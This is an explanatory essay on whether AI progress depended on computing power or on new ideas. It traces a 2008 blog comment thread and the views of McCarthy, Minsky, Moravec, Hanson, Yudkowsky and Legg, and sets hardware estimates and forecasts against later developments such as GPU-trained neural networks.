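# Does AI progress need more computing power? The 2008 argument and the evidence since

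## The question in 2008 and the terms it needs

Computing power is the number of arithmetic operations that a machine or group of machines can carry out. Researchers in artificial intelligence have disagreed for decades about how much of it their field needs. Some think the speed of machines determines how fast the field progresses, and that ideas follow once people have machines fast enough to try them. Others think nobody yet understands what to program, and that faster machines can't provide that understanding.

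In June 2008 Roadrunner, a supercomputer that IBM had built for Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first machine to pass a quadrillion calculations per second, according to TOP500's *June 2008* (2008), the announcement of a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. Two months later, a handful of people argued in the comments under a blog post about whether AI progress needs more computing power. Few of them were famous and the thread wandered, but it contains most of the positions that people still take.

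### The exchange of August 2008

The post was "Dreams of AI Design" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had helped to found. It was published on 26 August 2008, according to a later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Dreams of AI Design*. Yudkowsky criticized AI designs made of boxes with meaningful labels and arrows between them. He argued that such a diagram seems to explain thinking only because the reader's own mind fills in what the boxes do. He wanted things that work without a human to interpret the labels, such as Bayes's theorem (the rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief) or the search tree that lets a chess program look ahead move by move. His list of dreams included "massive parallelism", the hope that enough processors running side by side will add up to a mind.

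A commenter who signed as Aron asked how far a lack of suitable hardware was holding back artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to handle the full range of problems that people can. Yudkowsky answered that he did not think hardware was a constraint at all. He wrote that merely using one billion operations per second properly would be a tremendous challenge, since most programs waste them on inefficient algorithms. He added that if he knew what code to write, he would be writing it.

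Dan Burfoot, another commenter, thought that nobody could know what hardware AGI needed because nobody knew the requirements for AGI. He took Aron for a beginner and suggested practice projects, including the Boltzmann machines of the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, which Aron had already built.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes little by little on data. Aron's version, the restricted Boltzmann machine, has one layer of units for the data and a second, hidden layer for patterns in the data, with connections only between the two layers. Training adjusts these connections until the patterns the network generates resemble the real ones. Programmers build deeper networks by stacking these machines, with the hidden layer of one supplying the data for the next.

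Aron had written his for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how many stars a customer would give a film. Netflix offered a million dollars for predictions 10% better than its own. Entries were scored by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. When Yudkowsky described the contest in *The Netflix challenge and the advance of Science* (2006), the leaders were approaching a 5% improvement, with an error of about 0.90. That implies an error near 0.95 for Netflix's own program and a little under 0.86 for a winning entry, a difference of roughly a tenth of a star.

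He had then moved some of these programs onto Nvidia graphics cards, and they ran 20 to 100 times faster. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip designed to work out the colours of thousands of pixels at once. Each pixel needs only a simple calculation, and most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a GPU does many of them at the same time, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time but does each one very quickly. GPUs suit neural networks because most of a network's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers together, which can also be split into many simple calculations. Aron credited the speedup to this fine-grained parallelism, to faster access to memory, and to the GPU's design, which uses little circuitry for predicting what the program will do next, something an ordinary processor does constantly.

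Yudkowsky asked how much the speedup had reduced squared error. Aron suspected that the question was rhetorical, and gave no figure. He said the best methods did improve with extra parameters, but with steeply diminishing returns. Some of the top statistical programs took weeks to reach an answer, and would do slightly better if they ran for years. He said this might matter in a contest where people competed over tiny differences, but he didn't mean to connect it to general intelligence. He did not imagine that someone in a laboratory gets a one-exaflop computer, roughly a thousand times as fast as Roadrunner, puts a stack of Boltzmann machines on it "and then finally has a friend".

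He was encouraged by a more gradual prospect, that cheap parallel chips would make new video and audio programs possible at ordinary prices. He had seen a demonstration in which a user altered one frame of a video and the change spread automatically through the whole clip. Such programs did little that resembled thinking, but he considered them more like AI than earlier programs. In writing them, programmers would also develop the libraries and habits that parallel machines require. He wanted a "killer application" to attract more people, which suggests that he didn't think one existed yet.

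Burfoot was keener on speed. He wrote that he kept running into performance limits in his own work, partly because of bad coding and too many slow loops in Matlab (a popular language for numerical work). He still felt strongly that the field needed faster machines, because he expected full intelligence to require processing vast amounts of raw, unlabelled video and audio. He thought statistical learning on such data would soon make new advances possible. Another commenter wanted hardware that was simply faster and cheaper.

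Nobody in the thread listed applications that were waiting for more computation. The examples that came up were film ratings, video editing, audio, and the learning from raw recordings that Burfoot hoped for. People complained about slow progress in hardware as well as in ideas. Aron, for example, found the years from 2001 to 2006 disappointing for everything except graphics chips. So the claim that few applications needed faster machines was an impression that nobody in the thread contradicted or backed with a survey.

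### Two questions

There are two separate questions here. The first is whether the advances being made at the time needed more computing power than researchers had. The second is whether a breakthrough would soon follow if someone switched on a much faster supercomputer.

A person can answer one question without committing to an answer on the other. Aron said yes to the first, with modest gains, and no to the second. Yudkowsky said no to both. When a commenter asked how he would spend the budget of a government crash programme, Yudkowsky replied that he would turn it down. He would ask instead for $5 million a year for ten researchers and ten students, and perhaps as much again for outside projects that might help, but he did not ask for a computer. He said that with luck the group would be ready to start coding in under a decade.

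The economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier spent about ten years in AI research, raised whole brain emulation as an approach that does depend on computing power. Engineers would scan a particular human brain in fine detail and run a copy of it on a computer, without necessarily understanding intelligence first. Hanson expected this to be feasible within about half a century. It requires both a powerful enough computer and a good enough scanner, and in 2008 there was no such scan for a faster computer to run.

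Ben Goertzel, who led an open-source project called OpenCog, was the most optimistic person in the thread. He thought human-level AGI was reasonably likely within three to ten years, given enough funding for his design. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample, and $1.5 million might be enough. His estimate depended on money and programming effort. He wrote that he would seriously consider switching to something like brain scanning, quantum computing hardware or a totally different design only if the estimate proved wrong by a factor of ten.

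The first question is easier to test. Yudkowsky's challenge about squared error was the right test, and Aron's figure doesn't meet it, because a speedup of 20 to 100 times measures waiting time and not the quality of the predictions. Shorter waits do help research, though. A program that takes three weeks to run would finish in about a day at 20 times the speed, and in five hours at 100 times. Someone who could try 17 variations in a year could then try several hundred, or well over a thousand, and some ideas only turn up after many attempts. A yes to the first question might slowly lead to a yes to the second in this way, and Aron's case for small steps relies on something like this. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that more attempts don't help if they are all at the wrong kind of thing. The thread offered no evidence that could decide between them.

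### The units

People discussing computing power mix up amounts and speeds, partly because the abbreviations look alike. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, such as 3.7 times 0.25. It is a unit of work, as a mile is a unit of distance. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a unit of speed, like miles per hour. When people use "exaflop" and "petaflop" to describe machines, they mean speeds of 10^18 and 10^15 FLOP/s.

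IBM's *Breaking the petaflop barrier* compares these speeds with that of a person doing one calculation every second. That person would need more than 31,000 years to match one second's work by a machine running at a trillion FLOP/s, and over 31 million years to match one second of Roadrunner's. Yudkowsky's billion operations per second is about a millionth of Roadrunner's speed, and less than a good desktop computer could do in 2008. He was therefore making quite a strong claim, that researchers did not yet know how to make proper use of the desktop computers they had.

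A fast machine also helps only with work that can be split among its processors. A desktop computer running steadily at ten billion FLOP/s for three weeks would do about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP, which Roadrunner could in principle finish in 18 seconds. But many of the statistical programs that took weeks did so because each step needed the result of the one before, so thousands of processors couldn't run the steps at the same time.

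Training compute is the total FLOP used to build a model from data, and inference compute is the FLOP used to run the finished model. Similarly, a society pays for a doctor's education once and then pays a little for every consultation. The two amounts of compute can differ enormously. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay on computing hardware, uses the example of a network with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 to predict text. To produce a word or a piece of one, such a network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 350 billion FLOP. At Yudkowsky's billion operations per second, that would take nearly six minutes. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion pieces of text, and each took around three times as much computation because training also involves calculating how to adjust every parameter.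 The total is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, close to a trillion times the amount needed to produce a single piece of text.

People in 2008 seldom distinguished the computation needed to run an AI system from the computation needed to train it. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, forecast superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, partly by estimating when hardware would match the processing power of the human brain. That comparison most naturally applies to running a mind, and training one from data requires a separate estimate. By contrast, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), on how much computation a human-level system would need, specifies at the outset that it means running the system, not training it.

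### AI in 2008

AI at the time was useful but narrow. Anthes (2009), in *AI Comes Of Age*, surveyed the field that winter and found machine learning central to many applications, such as speech recognition that adapted to its owner's voice, shopping recommendations and automated bidding for search advertisements. A Microsoft system predicted about half of the unusual traffic jams around Seattle half an hour ahead. A Stanford robot could take a spoken request for a stapler, find it in the next room and bring it back. Older expert systems, whose programmers had written in specialists' rules by hand, had failed whenever something unforeseen happened. Anthes attributed the recent progress to clever algorithms and above all to the flood of data from the internet and a growing number of physical sensors, and did not list faster processors as a cause.

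Computers could not hold an open-ended conversation. One commenter on an earlier Yudkowsky post went back to ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, and thought it deserved to beat the recent winners of chatbot competitions. Neural networks were not the obvious approach to AI. A commenter under *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a Yudkowsky post from late 2008, recalled that people had for a while used "neural networks" to mean statistical learning in general, and that support vector machines, which sort examples by finding the widest gap between two groups, had been in fashion a few years earlier. Andrew Ng, who led the Stanford robot project, told Anthes that computers as intelligent as people would not arrive within ten years and might take more than a hundred.

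The typical researcher worked on a desktop machine with two or four processor cores and a theoretical peak speed of some tens of billions of FLOP/s. Roadrunner had the computing power of tens of thousands of these desktops. AI researchers had never had machines of that class, and the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) gave two reasons: the field could not have afforded a serious supercomputer even by pooling decades of its funding, and John McCarthy, one of its founders, had taught generations of students that they didn't need one.

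In the comments under Yudkowsky's *An AI New Timer* (2008), Hanson said his impression was that veterans of the field gave only moderate weight to the limits of their computers. He thought they were discouraged by how many small innovations AI still seemed to need, and how slowly those came. Yudkowsky thought AI needed only a few innovations, but large ones. In the post, he had described blaming past failures on a lack of computing power as a way of running from the problem, because it lets a researcher avoid facing a blank sheet of paper.

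## The case that ideas were missing, not computing power

John McCarthy had taught his students that they didn't need a supercomputer, and he still held that view in 2007. That November he revised *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a set of questions and answers for laymen. On whether computers were fast enough to be intelligent, he wrote that some people thought AI needed much faster machines as well as new ideas. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if only people had known how to program them.

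This is a strong claim. The Cray-1, a supercomputer of the late 1970s, did about 100 million operations per second, by the figures in J. Storrs Hall's *HEPP* (Foresight Institute, 2009), an article on how much processing power would match a human brain. Roadrunner was ten million times as fast. Even Yudkowsky's billion operations per second was at least ten times what McCarthy had in mind.

### McCarthy's argument

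McCarthy thought of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, only some of which researchers had worked out how to program. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had suggested that all normal humans share the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in quantity, which McCarthy took to mean speed and memory. Computers, in his view, had plenty of speed and memory but could do only what their designers understood well enough to program, so a program might have abilities that children don't develop until their teens and lack others that a two-year-old has.

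He didn't set this out as a formal argument, but it has roughly these steps:

1. A program has only the abilities that its designers understand well enough to write into it.
2. A faster computer runs the same program in less time, and its designers understand no more than they did before.
3. So if a program lacks an ability, a faster computer won't supply it.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) describes trying, at age twelve, to write a program that would learn from experience and pass for human in conversation. He wrote a good user interface and a good routine for splitting up the user's sentences, but got stuck on the subroutine that was supposed to understand the question and produce an intelligent answer. A Cray-1 supercomputer would have run his program faster, but it would not have supplied the missing subroutine.

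Aaronson also mentions a fact from the theory of computation that supports the second step. Above a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, though some do it more slowly. A fast machine therefore can't compute anything that a slow one couldn't compute eventually, given enough memory. But the slow one may take a million years, so this doesn't show that the computers of 1977 were fast enough. McCarthy needed another reason to think that intelligence doesn't take an enormous amount of computation.

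He argued that whenever people outperform computers at a task, or computers need a great deal of computation to match people, the programs' designers don't understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. His main example was chess programs, which had reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He expected that people who understood chess better would write equally good programs that needed far less computation. Go programs were still very bad. He thought this was because nobody had managed to program what human players do, which is to mentally divide a position into smaller ones, analyse each, and then consider how they interact.

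Chess fits the claim that heavy computation is a sign of missing understanding. But it counts against the claim that computation can't make up for missing understanding, because chess programs did play at grandmaster level. McCarthy disliked this way of winning and compared it to geneticists breeding fruit flies to win races instead of studying inheritance. That's a fair complaint if the goal is to learn how thinking works, but chess still shows that faster machines make programs more capable.

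### What other researchers said

The history of the field seemed to support McCarthy's view. By Hall's rule of thumb, computers at a given price become about 300 times as fast every decade, or roughly 30 million times as fast over thirty years. If speed had been the main thing missing, this increase should have produced noticeable results by 2008.

Roger Schank, who had worked on AI since its early decades, used to tell reporters in the 1970s and 1980s that machines as smart as people would arrive within his lifetime. In *AI?*, Schank (2008) took this back, partly because he was now a lot older and "we are barely closer to creating smart machines". He didn't expect them in his grandson's lifetime either, though he did expect useful specialist programs, such as one that knew about every shipping accident and its causes.

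His explanation was that people speak properly and make decisions without being able to say how, and the reasons they give are mostly worked out afterwards. He thought expert systems had failed because they relied on the rules that experts could consciously state. He pointed out that human experts get faster as they learn more, while expert systems got slower with every rule that programmers added. A faster computer would have hidden this problem for a while without fixing it.

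Schank's account makes McCarthy's first step look like a bigger obstacle to AI than McCarthy suggested. If designers have to understand an ability before they can program it, and can't learn how it works by asking the people who have it, progress will be slow however powerful the hardware is.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, agreed with McCarthy about computers. In *Smart Machines*, Minsky (1996) wrote that they were already powerful enough to simulate artificial minds, provided that someone described those minds clearly enough to program. He said in the same piece that AI only really began to grow in the 1960s, when faster machines with larger memories arrived, but he thought hardware had since stopped being the limit. Hall, writing in 2007, complained that Minsky "keeps insisting" on this, and put Minsky's figure at 10^11 operations per second, about the speed of a top-end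 PC. Hall's own estimate for simulating a brain neuron by neuron was 10^16, or 100,000 times as much.

Wood (2010), in *Progress with AI*, quotes an analogy Hall offered on Minsky's behalf to explain why so much less computing power might be enough. A bird is immensely complex, with muscles, bones, feathers and a nervous system, but an aeroplane flies with far fewer moving parts. Engineers might be able to simplify the brain in the same way. The analogy is a good reason to think that copying every neuron is unnecessary, but it doesn't show how much simplification is possible, so it doesn't help Minsky justify any particular figure.

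In April 2008, two months before the announcement about Roadrunner, Minsky gave a talk on what had gone wrong with AI. His slides, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?* (Minsky, 2008), state that no program could tell a dog from a cat or answer questions that any four-year-old can. He thought progress had been rapid until around 1980, when researchers split into camps that each pursued a single method. He listed a defect for each camp: rule-based systems didn't scale well, formal logic was too rigid for analogies, statistical methods didn't support good abstractions, and neural networks didn't support reflective thought. He didn't list slow computers as a defect for any camp. He wanted a large body of commonsense knowledge and programs that could switch to another way of thinking when they got stuck.

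Aaronson was reacting to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had extended a series of exponential trends, including the growth of computing power, and concluded that machines would transform human life by about 2045. Aaronson mainly objected that researchers didn't know how to answer much easier questions that they would probably have to answer first. Forced to guess, he would have said human-level AI needed many more centuries or millennia of work. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Moore's Law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, was useless for predicting AI. But he also thought Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance for knowledge that the problem was hard. Powered flight had looked fifty years away or impossible when it was five years away. So AI could be close even if ideas are missing, because nobody can predict when someone will find them.

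Hanson, who reported the impression that AI veterans gave computing power only moderate weight, thought Schank's long experience of trying to build general AI deserved respect. Yudkowsky answered that knowing about the mind is different from being able to forecast six decades ahead. It is also a problem to treat the veterans as independent witnesses, because McCarthy and Minsky both attended the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. Much of the work they were judging consisted of programs whose contents people had written by hand. They had good evidence that building programs this way was hard, but much less evidence about what very large learning programs would do, because nobody had been able to run any.

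Hall makes a related objection. He thought the shortage of computing power had pushed early researchers towards methods that ran quickly on the machines they had, and that they wasted a huge effort making methods efficient before they had any that worked. He also reports Moravec's argument that a slump in funding through the 1970s and 1980s cancelled out the improvement in hardware, leaving AI researchers with no more computing power than before. If this is right, the thirty years of disappointment are weaker evidence that ideas were missing than they seem. The supply of ideas would also have depended partly on the machines, which makes it hard to argue that the field lacked only ideas or only computing power.

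### Yudkowsky and the value of a better method

Yudkowsky shared McCarthy's opinion of hardware and was more specific about what was missing. He and Hanson argued about this from 2008 onwards, though mostly about whether an AI that improved itself could overtake the rest of the world within weeks or hours. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. A pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, later searched the book for testable predictions and published the results as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023).

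In the passages that 1a3orn quotes, Yudkowsky says that intelligence is about architecture, meaning the overall design of a mind, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. He thought that about ten such insights, or possibly only one or two, separated the AI of the time from something superhuman. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and maybe on one from 1996. He noted that human brains are four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thought we could learn very little from this because most of the difference between the species was almost certainly in the algorithms. He allowed that some large agency might build the first advanced AI on huge amounts of hardware, but he didn't expect the hardware to be the important part.

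Minsky would have disagreed about the number of insights. He thought the brain worked on hundreds or perhaps thousands of principles, and that psychologists who looked for a few powerful ones had "physics envy". People who agreed that ideas were missing could therefore disagree widely about how soon anyone would find enough of them.

Wood quotes Yudkowsky's best example of the value of ideas, a calculation he attributes to Geordie Rose of the quantum computing company D-Wave. IBM's Blue Gene/L, a 2007 supercomputer, would take ten years to factor a 75-digit number using the best method of 1977. An Apple II, a home computer from 1977, would take three years using the method of 2007. Yudkowsky said that for anything except a very easy AI problem, he would much rather have modern theory and an Apple II than 1970s theory and a Blue Gene.

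By Hall's figures, a Blue Gene did over 10^14 operations per second, while an early Macintosh, which was later and faster than the Apple II, did about 300,000. The supercomputer was at least 300 million times as fast as the Apple II, yet it took three times as long. So the newer method must have needed roughly a billionth as many operations.

But factoring is an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians can state the problem exactly, prove things about it, and check an answer by multiplying. Nobody in 2008 could state the problem of intelligence that exactly. The example also begins after someone has found the better method, so it shows how much computing a good idea can save, but not whether people find good ideas for AI by thinking hard or by trying things on fast machines.

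### Abilities that nobody wrote down

McCarthy's first step, that a program has only the abilities its designers understand, is true of expert systems but not of programs that learn.

In Minsky's dog and cat example, someone writing the program by hand would have to specify what distinguishes a cat's face from a small dog's, in every pose and light, in terms of the brightness of individual pixels. Nobody knows how to do that. The designer of a neural network collects labelled photographs instead. Training adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made each guess slightly better, until the network can sort photographs it has never seen. The designer understands how to calculate the adjustments, but nobody has to understand how to tell a dog from a cat. The finished network doesn't provide an explanation either, because it is just a long list of numbers.

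This also avoids Schank's problem, because people don't need to be able to say how they recognise things as long as they can supply examples.

McCarthy thought a "child machine" that learned from experience and reading would work eventually, but that existing programs were not yet good enough. He objected, correctly, that a program can learn only what its way of representing information allows, and that almost all learning systems were very limited in this respect. But what a neural network can represent depends partly on how many parameters it has, and computing power limits how many parameters people can train. So, at least for neural networks, McCarthy's objection is a reason to want more computing power.

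Minsky had a more direct reason for doubt, since he had tried building a learning machine himself. His machine, built in the early 1950s from about four hundred vacuum tubes, simulated a rat finding its way through a maze. He recalls that it took longer to learn harder problems, that it didn't seem to learn some at all, and that larger networks sometimes made things worse. This helped turn him towards designing intelligence from the top down. His conclusion was reasonable at the time, but it came from a tiny machine with an early training method, and he couldn't have known how a network millions of times larger would behave.

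Go later provided a fairly clean test of McCarthy's diagnosis. He predicted that AI research would overcome its weakness at Go sooner or later, and it did. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play at a superhuman level without studying any human games, as 1a3orn recounts. Its designers didn't have to work out how people divide a position into parts, the mechanism McCarthy thought was missing, and then program it. The network may or may not have learned to do something similar.

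Part of his argument still holds. A learning method is itself an idea, and computing power does very little for a program that has no way of turning it into ability. A supercomputer would not have made up for Aaronson's missing subroutine. McCarthy's remark about efficiency may be right too. One commenter under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* described modern training as a brute-force search for the right algorithm using a lot of data, and pointed out that the human brain manages without this. If so, there is a way to learn that needs far less computation and data, and researchers have not found it. But the conclusion that speed can't supply a missing ability no longer holds, because computation can substitute for an understanding of the task. This takes a great deal of computation and a great many examples, and the designers still can't explain the ability that results.

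### Should Yudkowsky have been surprised?

1a3orn judged Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions by whose view would have left a reader more surprised by what followed, and concluded that on computing power Yudkowsky was "quite wrong" and Hanson was right. Hanson had said that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. 1a3orn thought this was more or less how modern neural networks took off in 2012, when researchers used GPUs to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computation used in training runs doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 65,000, and 1a3orn thought these increases were nearly always key to the improvement in results. Someone who believed in 2008 that algorithms mattered far more than hardware would not have expected this.

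In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which 1a3orn quotes, Yudkowsky agreed that many of the interesting results had come from people using huge amounts of computation. He attributed this to the researchers' cognitive limitations "rather than a basic fact about computer science". In his view, a clever enough person could still have got those results on a small computer.

Some commenters under the post defended him on other grounds. One argued that if researchers in 2008 had received a shipment of modern GPUs, they might have invented today's methods somewhat faster. If they had instead received the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, they would probably have got pretty far, pretty quickly, on their own hardware. This commenter thought the real shortage for most of the period had been researchers' time to think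 of experiments and run them. No one can test this thought experiment, and 1a3orn's complaint was that algorithms without huge amounts of computation had in fact achieved almost nothing.

Another commenter distinguished the compute needed to train a model from the compute needed to run it. By 2023 a language model could run on a laptop, and only training took a lot of compute. This supports Yudkowsky, whose claim was about running a mind on a desktop. A network with 7 billion parameters, a typical size for the small models people ran at home, does about 14 billion FLOP for each token (a word or part of a word). A 2008 desktop running at ten billion FLOP/s would have needed about a second and a half per token, though it would have struggled to hold the network in memory. 1a3orn replied that these small models were much worse than the large ones and couldn't go on learning, whereas Yudkowsky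 had been talking about a mind at the human level.

The two sides are partly judging different claims. Yudkowsky claimed it was possible to fit a human-level mind on a 2008 desktop. Nothing that happened between 2008 and 2023 could refute that, because there may always be a better algorithm that nobody has thought of. He also expected AI to be mostly a matter of algorithms, with hardware in a minor role. That was a prediction about what people would actually do, and 1a3orn has the stronger argument about it.

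Hanson's predictions were also mixed. He correctly expected future AI to need a great deal of both computing power and knowledge, but he admired Cyc, a project in which people typed in a vast database of facts about the world by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no chance of working well, and 1a3orn gives that point to Yudkowsky. One commenter went further and thought that Hanson's overall view would have ruled out the success of neural networks, because he expected intelligence to need a lot of custom engineering for different skills.

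## The case that computing power comes first

Hans Moravec disagreed with McCarthy, then his advisor, about AI's need for computing power. In the early 1970s Moravec was working on robot vision at Stanford, trying to judge distances from pairs of camera images, and the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought AI was missing ideas, which he jokingly estimated at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

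*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) compares AI to flight. Inventors with weak engines struggled, but with a powerful enough engine even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers refined the aerodynamics later, once they had bad aeroplanes to learn from. Moravec expected fast computers to help AI researchers similarly, by letting them try clumsy methods, compare the results and improve on them. He estimated that the PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, was at least 100,000 times too slow to match human vision.

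*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976) had already replied to an earlier essay along these lines. McCarthy calculated from Moravec's own figures that a PDP-10 should fully process a large picture in 160,000 seconds, just under two days. If only speed was missing, he argued, Moravec should be able to demonstrate his solution in slow motion. This is a good objection, and Moravec had no such program. But a researcher who needs two days per picture can test fewer than 200 pictures a year, which makes it very hard to find the right program. McCarthy also conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include a million-fold increase in processing power.

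### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's best-known estimate is in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). He measured computers in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An instruction is one step of a program, so MIPS and FLOP/s aren't quite the same, but the difference hardly matters in an estimate this rough.

He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood what it does and robot vision programs did something similar. The calculation goes like this:

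1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one signals edges or motion in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Matching the whole brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

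The third step is the doubtful one, since it assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does about as much useful computation as a cubic millimetre of retina. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the essay when it came out, preferred to count neurons. By that measure the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate 10 to 100 times lower than Moravec's. Sandberg also tried counting signals between small columns of cells in the cortex, and got 10^16 operations per second, 100 times higher than Moravec's estimate. Moravec defended using volume, arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. He also thought counting signals was a mistake, because what matters is the result of the computation.

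Moravec's own figure had also changed, from 10^12 in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 by the late 1990s. He thought computers were doubling in performance every year, and at that rate an error of a factor of ten shifts the date by only a little more than three years.

Moravec looked for support in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess at an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had an independent way to measure Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

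Moravec expected the supercomputers of about 2008 to be more than powerful enough to imitate a person, but thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do so when there were already so many people. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense in the 2020s, when their "brains" would cost about $1,000. His price forecast has held up well. By 2022, a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do nearly 10^14 FLOP/s, at least on the parallel work that suits GPUs.

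### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

By Moravec's reckoning a housefly is worth about 100 MIPS. He claimed that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990.

During those decades computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful, but AI researchers used the gain to get cheaper machines and more of them, each still providing roughly 1 MIPS. In the 1960s they used computers costing a few million dollars. By the early 1980s many groups had $100,000 VAX computers, and a few years later individual researchers had their own $10,000 workstations. In 1990 a cheap personal computer cost $1,000. So during the field's thirty disappointing years nobody tested what a much faster machine would do, except in a few areas such as chess, where computer companies lent their best hardware for the publicity.

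The speed available to a single AI program then began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec thought the results were already visible. In the 1980s robots could not reliably cross a room, but now they were driving across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, and at 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years.

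The way programs worked also changed. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec thought this happened because a faster machine can evaluate more possibilities with more adjustable settings, and a learning procedure adjusts these settings better than an overworked programmer. If that's right, faster machines made it worthwhile to use a kind of program that doesn't depend on its designer understanding the task.

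Hanson raised two valid objections in his comments on the essay. One was that Moravec's examples of chess, vision, speech and handwriting came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need too much computing power. Those researchers chose problems where the obstacle seemed to be how much a program knew, and Moravec had not shown that faster machines would help there. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster machines would speed up the gathering of that knowledge, and Moravec did not answer directly. Language models have since shown that faster machines can help, because training on text converts computing power into knowledge, as long as people have already written the text.

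Hanson also asked whose computer was supposed to matter. If progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed up progress by firing nearly all researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec built a small model of this idea. He assumed that 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would have to wait until year 20 for machines fast enough for human-level AI. Ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each would have them by year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, since many discoveries depend on luck "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

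Moravec also said that if a few researchers got 100 trillion operations per second overnight, which was his estimate of the brain's computing power, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". So he thought computing power set the pace of AI under normal conditions, but he didn't think that switching on one enormous machine would produce a breakthrough.

### Legg's forecasts

Shane Legg was a researcher at University College London in 2009, and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. That December he posted his annual review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" in whether AGI was possible, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

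This sounds like Yudkowsky's position, except that Legg thought growth in computing power would remain important for two reasons. Researchers could use it to search for the right algorithms, and the algorithms they found could be less efficient. A lab with 100 times the computing power can test about 100 times as many candidate programs of the same size. Or it can run a program that wastes 99% of its operations in the time a program with no waste would have taken on the old machine. So more computing power brings AGI closer even when machines are already fast enough in principle.

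Legg knew about the effect of graphics chips, which Aron had reported a year earlier. He had read that they made training about 100 times faster for deep belief networks, the stacks of Boltzmann machines that Aron had been building. He also noted that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10^13 FLOP/s on matrix multiplication, a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

One commenter objected that the brain runs on 30 watts, so computer hardware must be taking the wrong approach. Legg answered that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock speed. At a tenth of the speed, a core uses a hundredth of the energy and does a tenth of the work. A hundred such cores therefore use the same energy as the original and do ten times as much work, provided the work can be divided among them. GPUs were moving toward many slower cores, and the brain was a much more extreme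 case, with neurons that fire at most hundreds of times a second.

Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020. The record holder that year, Japan's Fugaku, reached a little under half of that. Frontier, built by the American company HPE, passed 10^18 in mid-2022, starting a run of eight consecutive rankings that HPE (2025) says its machines have led. Legg's forecast was about two years too early, which is good for an eleven-year forecast of exponential growth.

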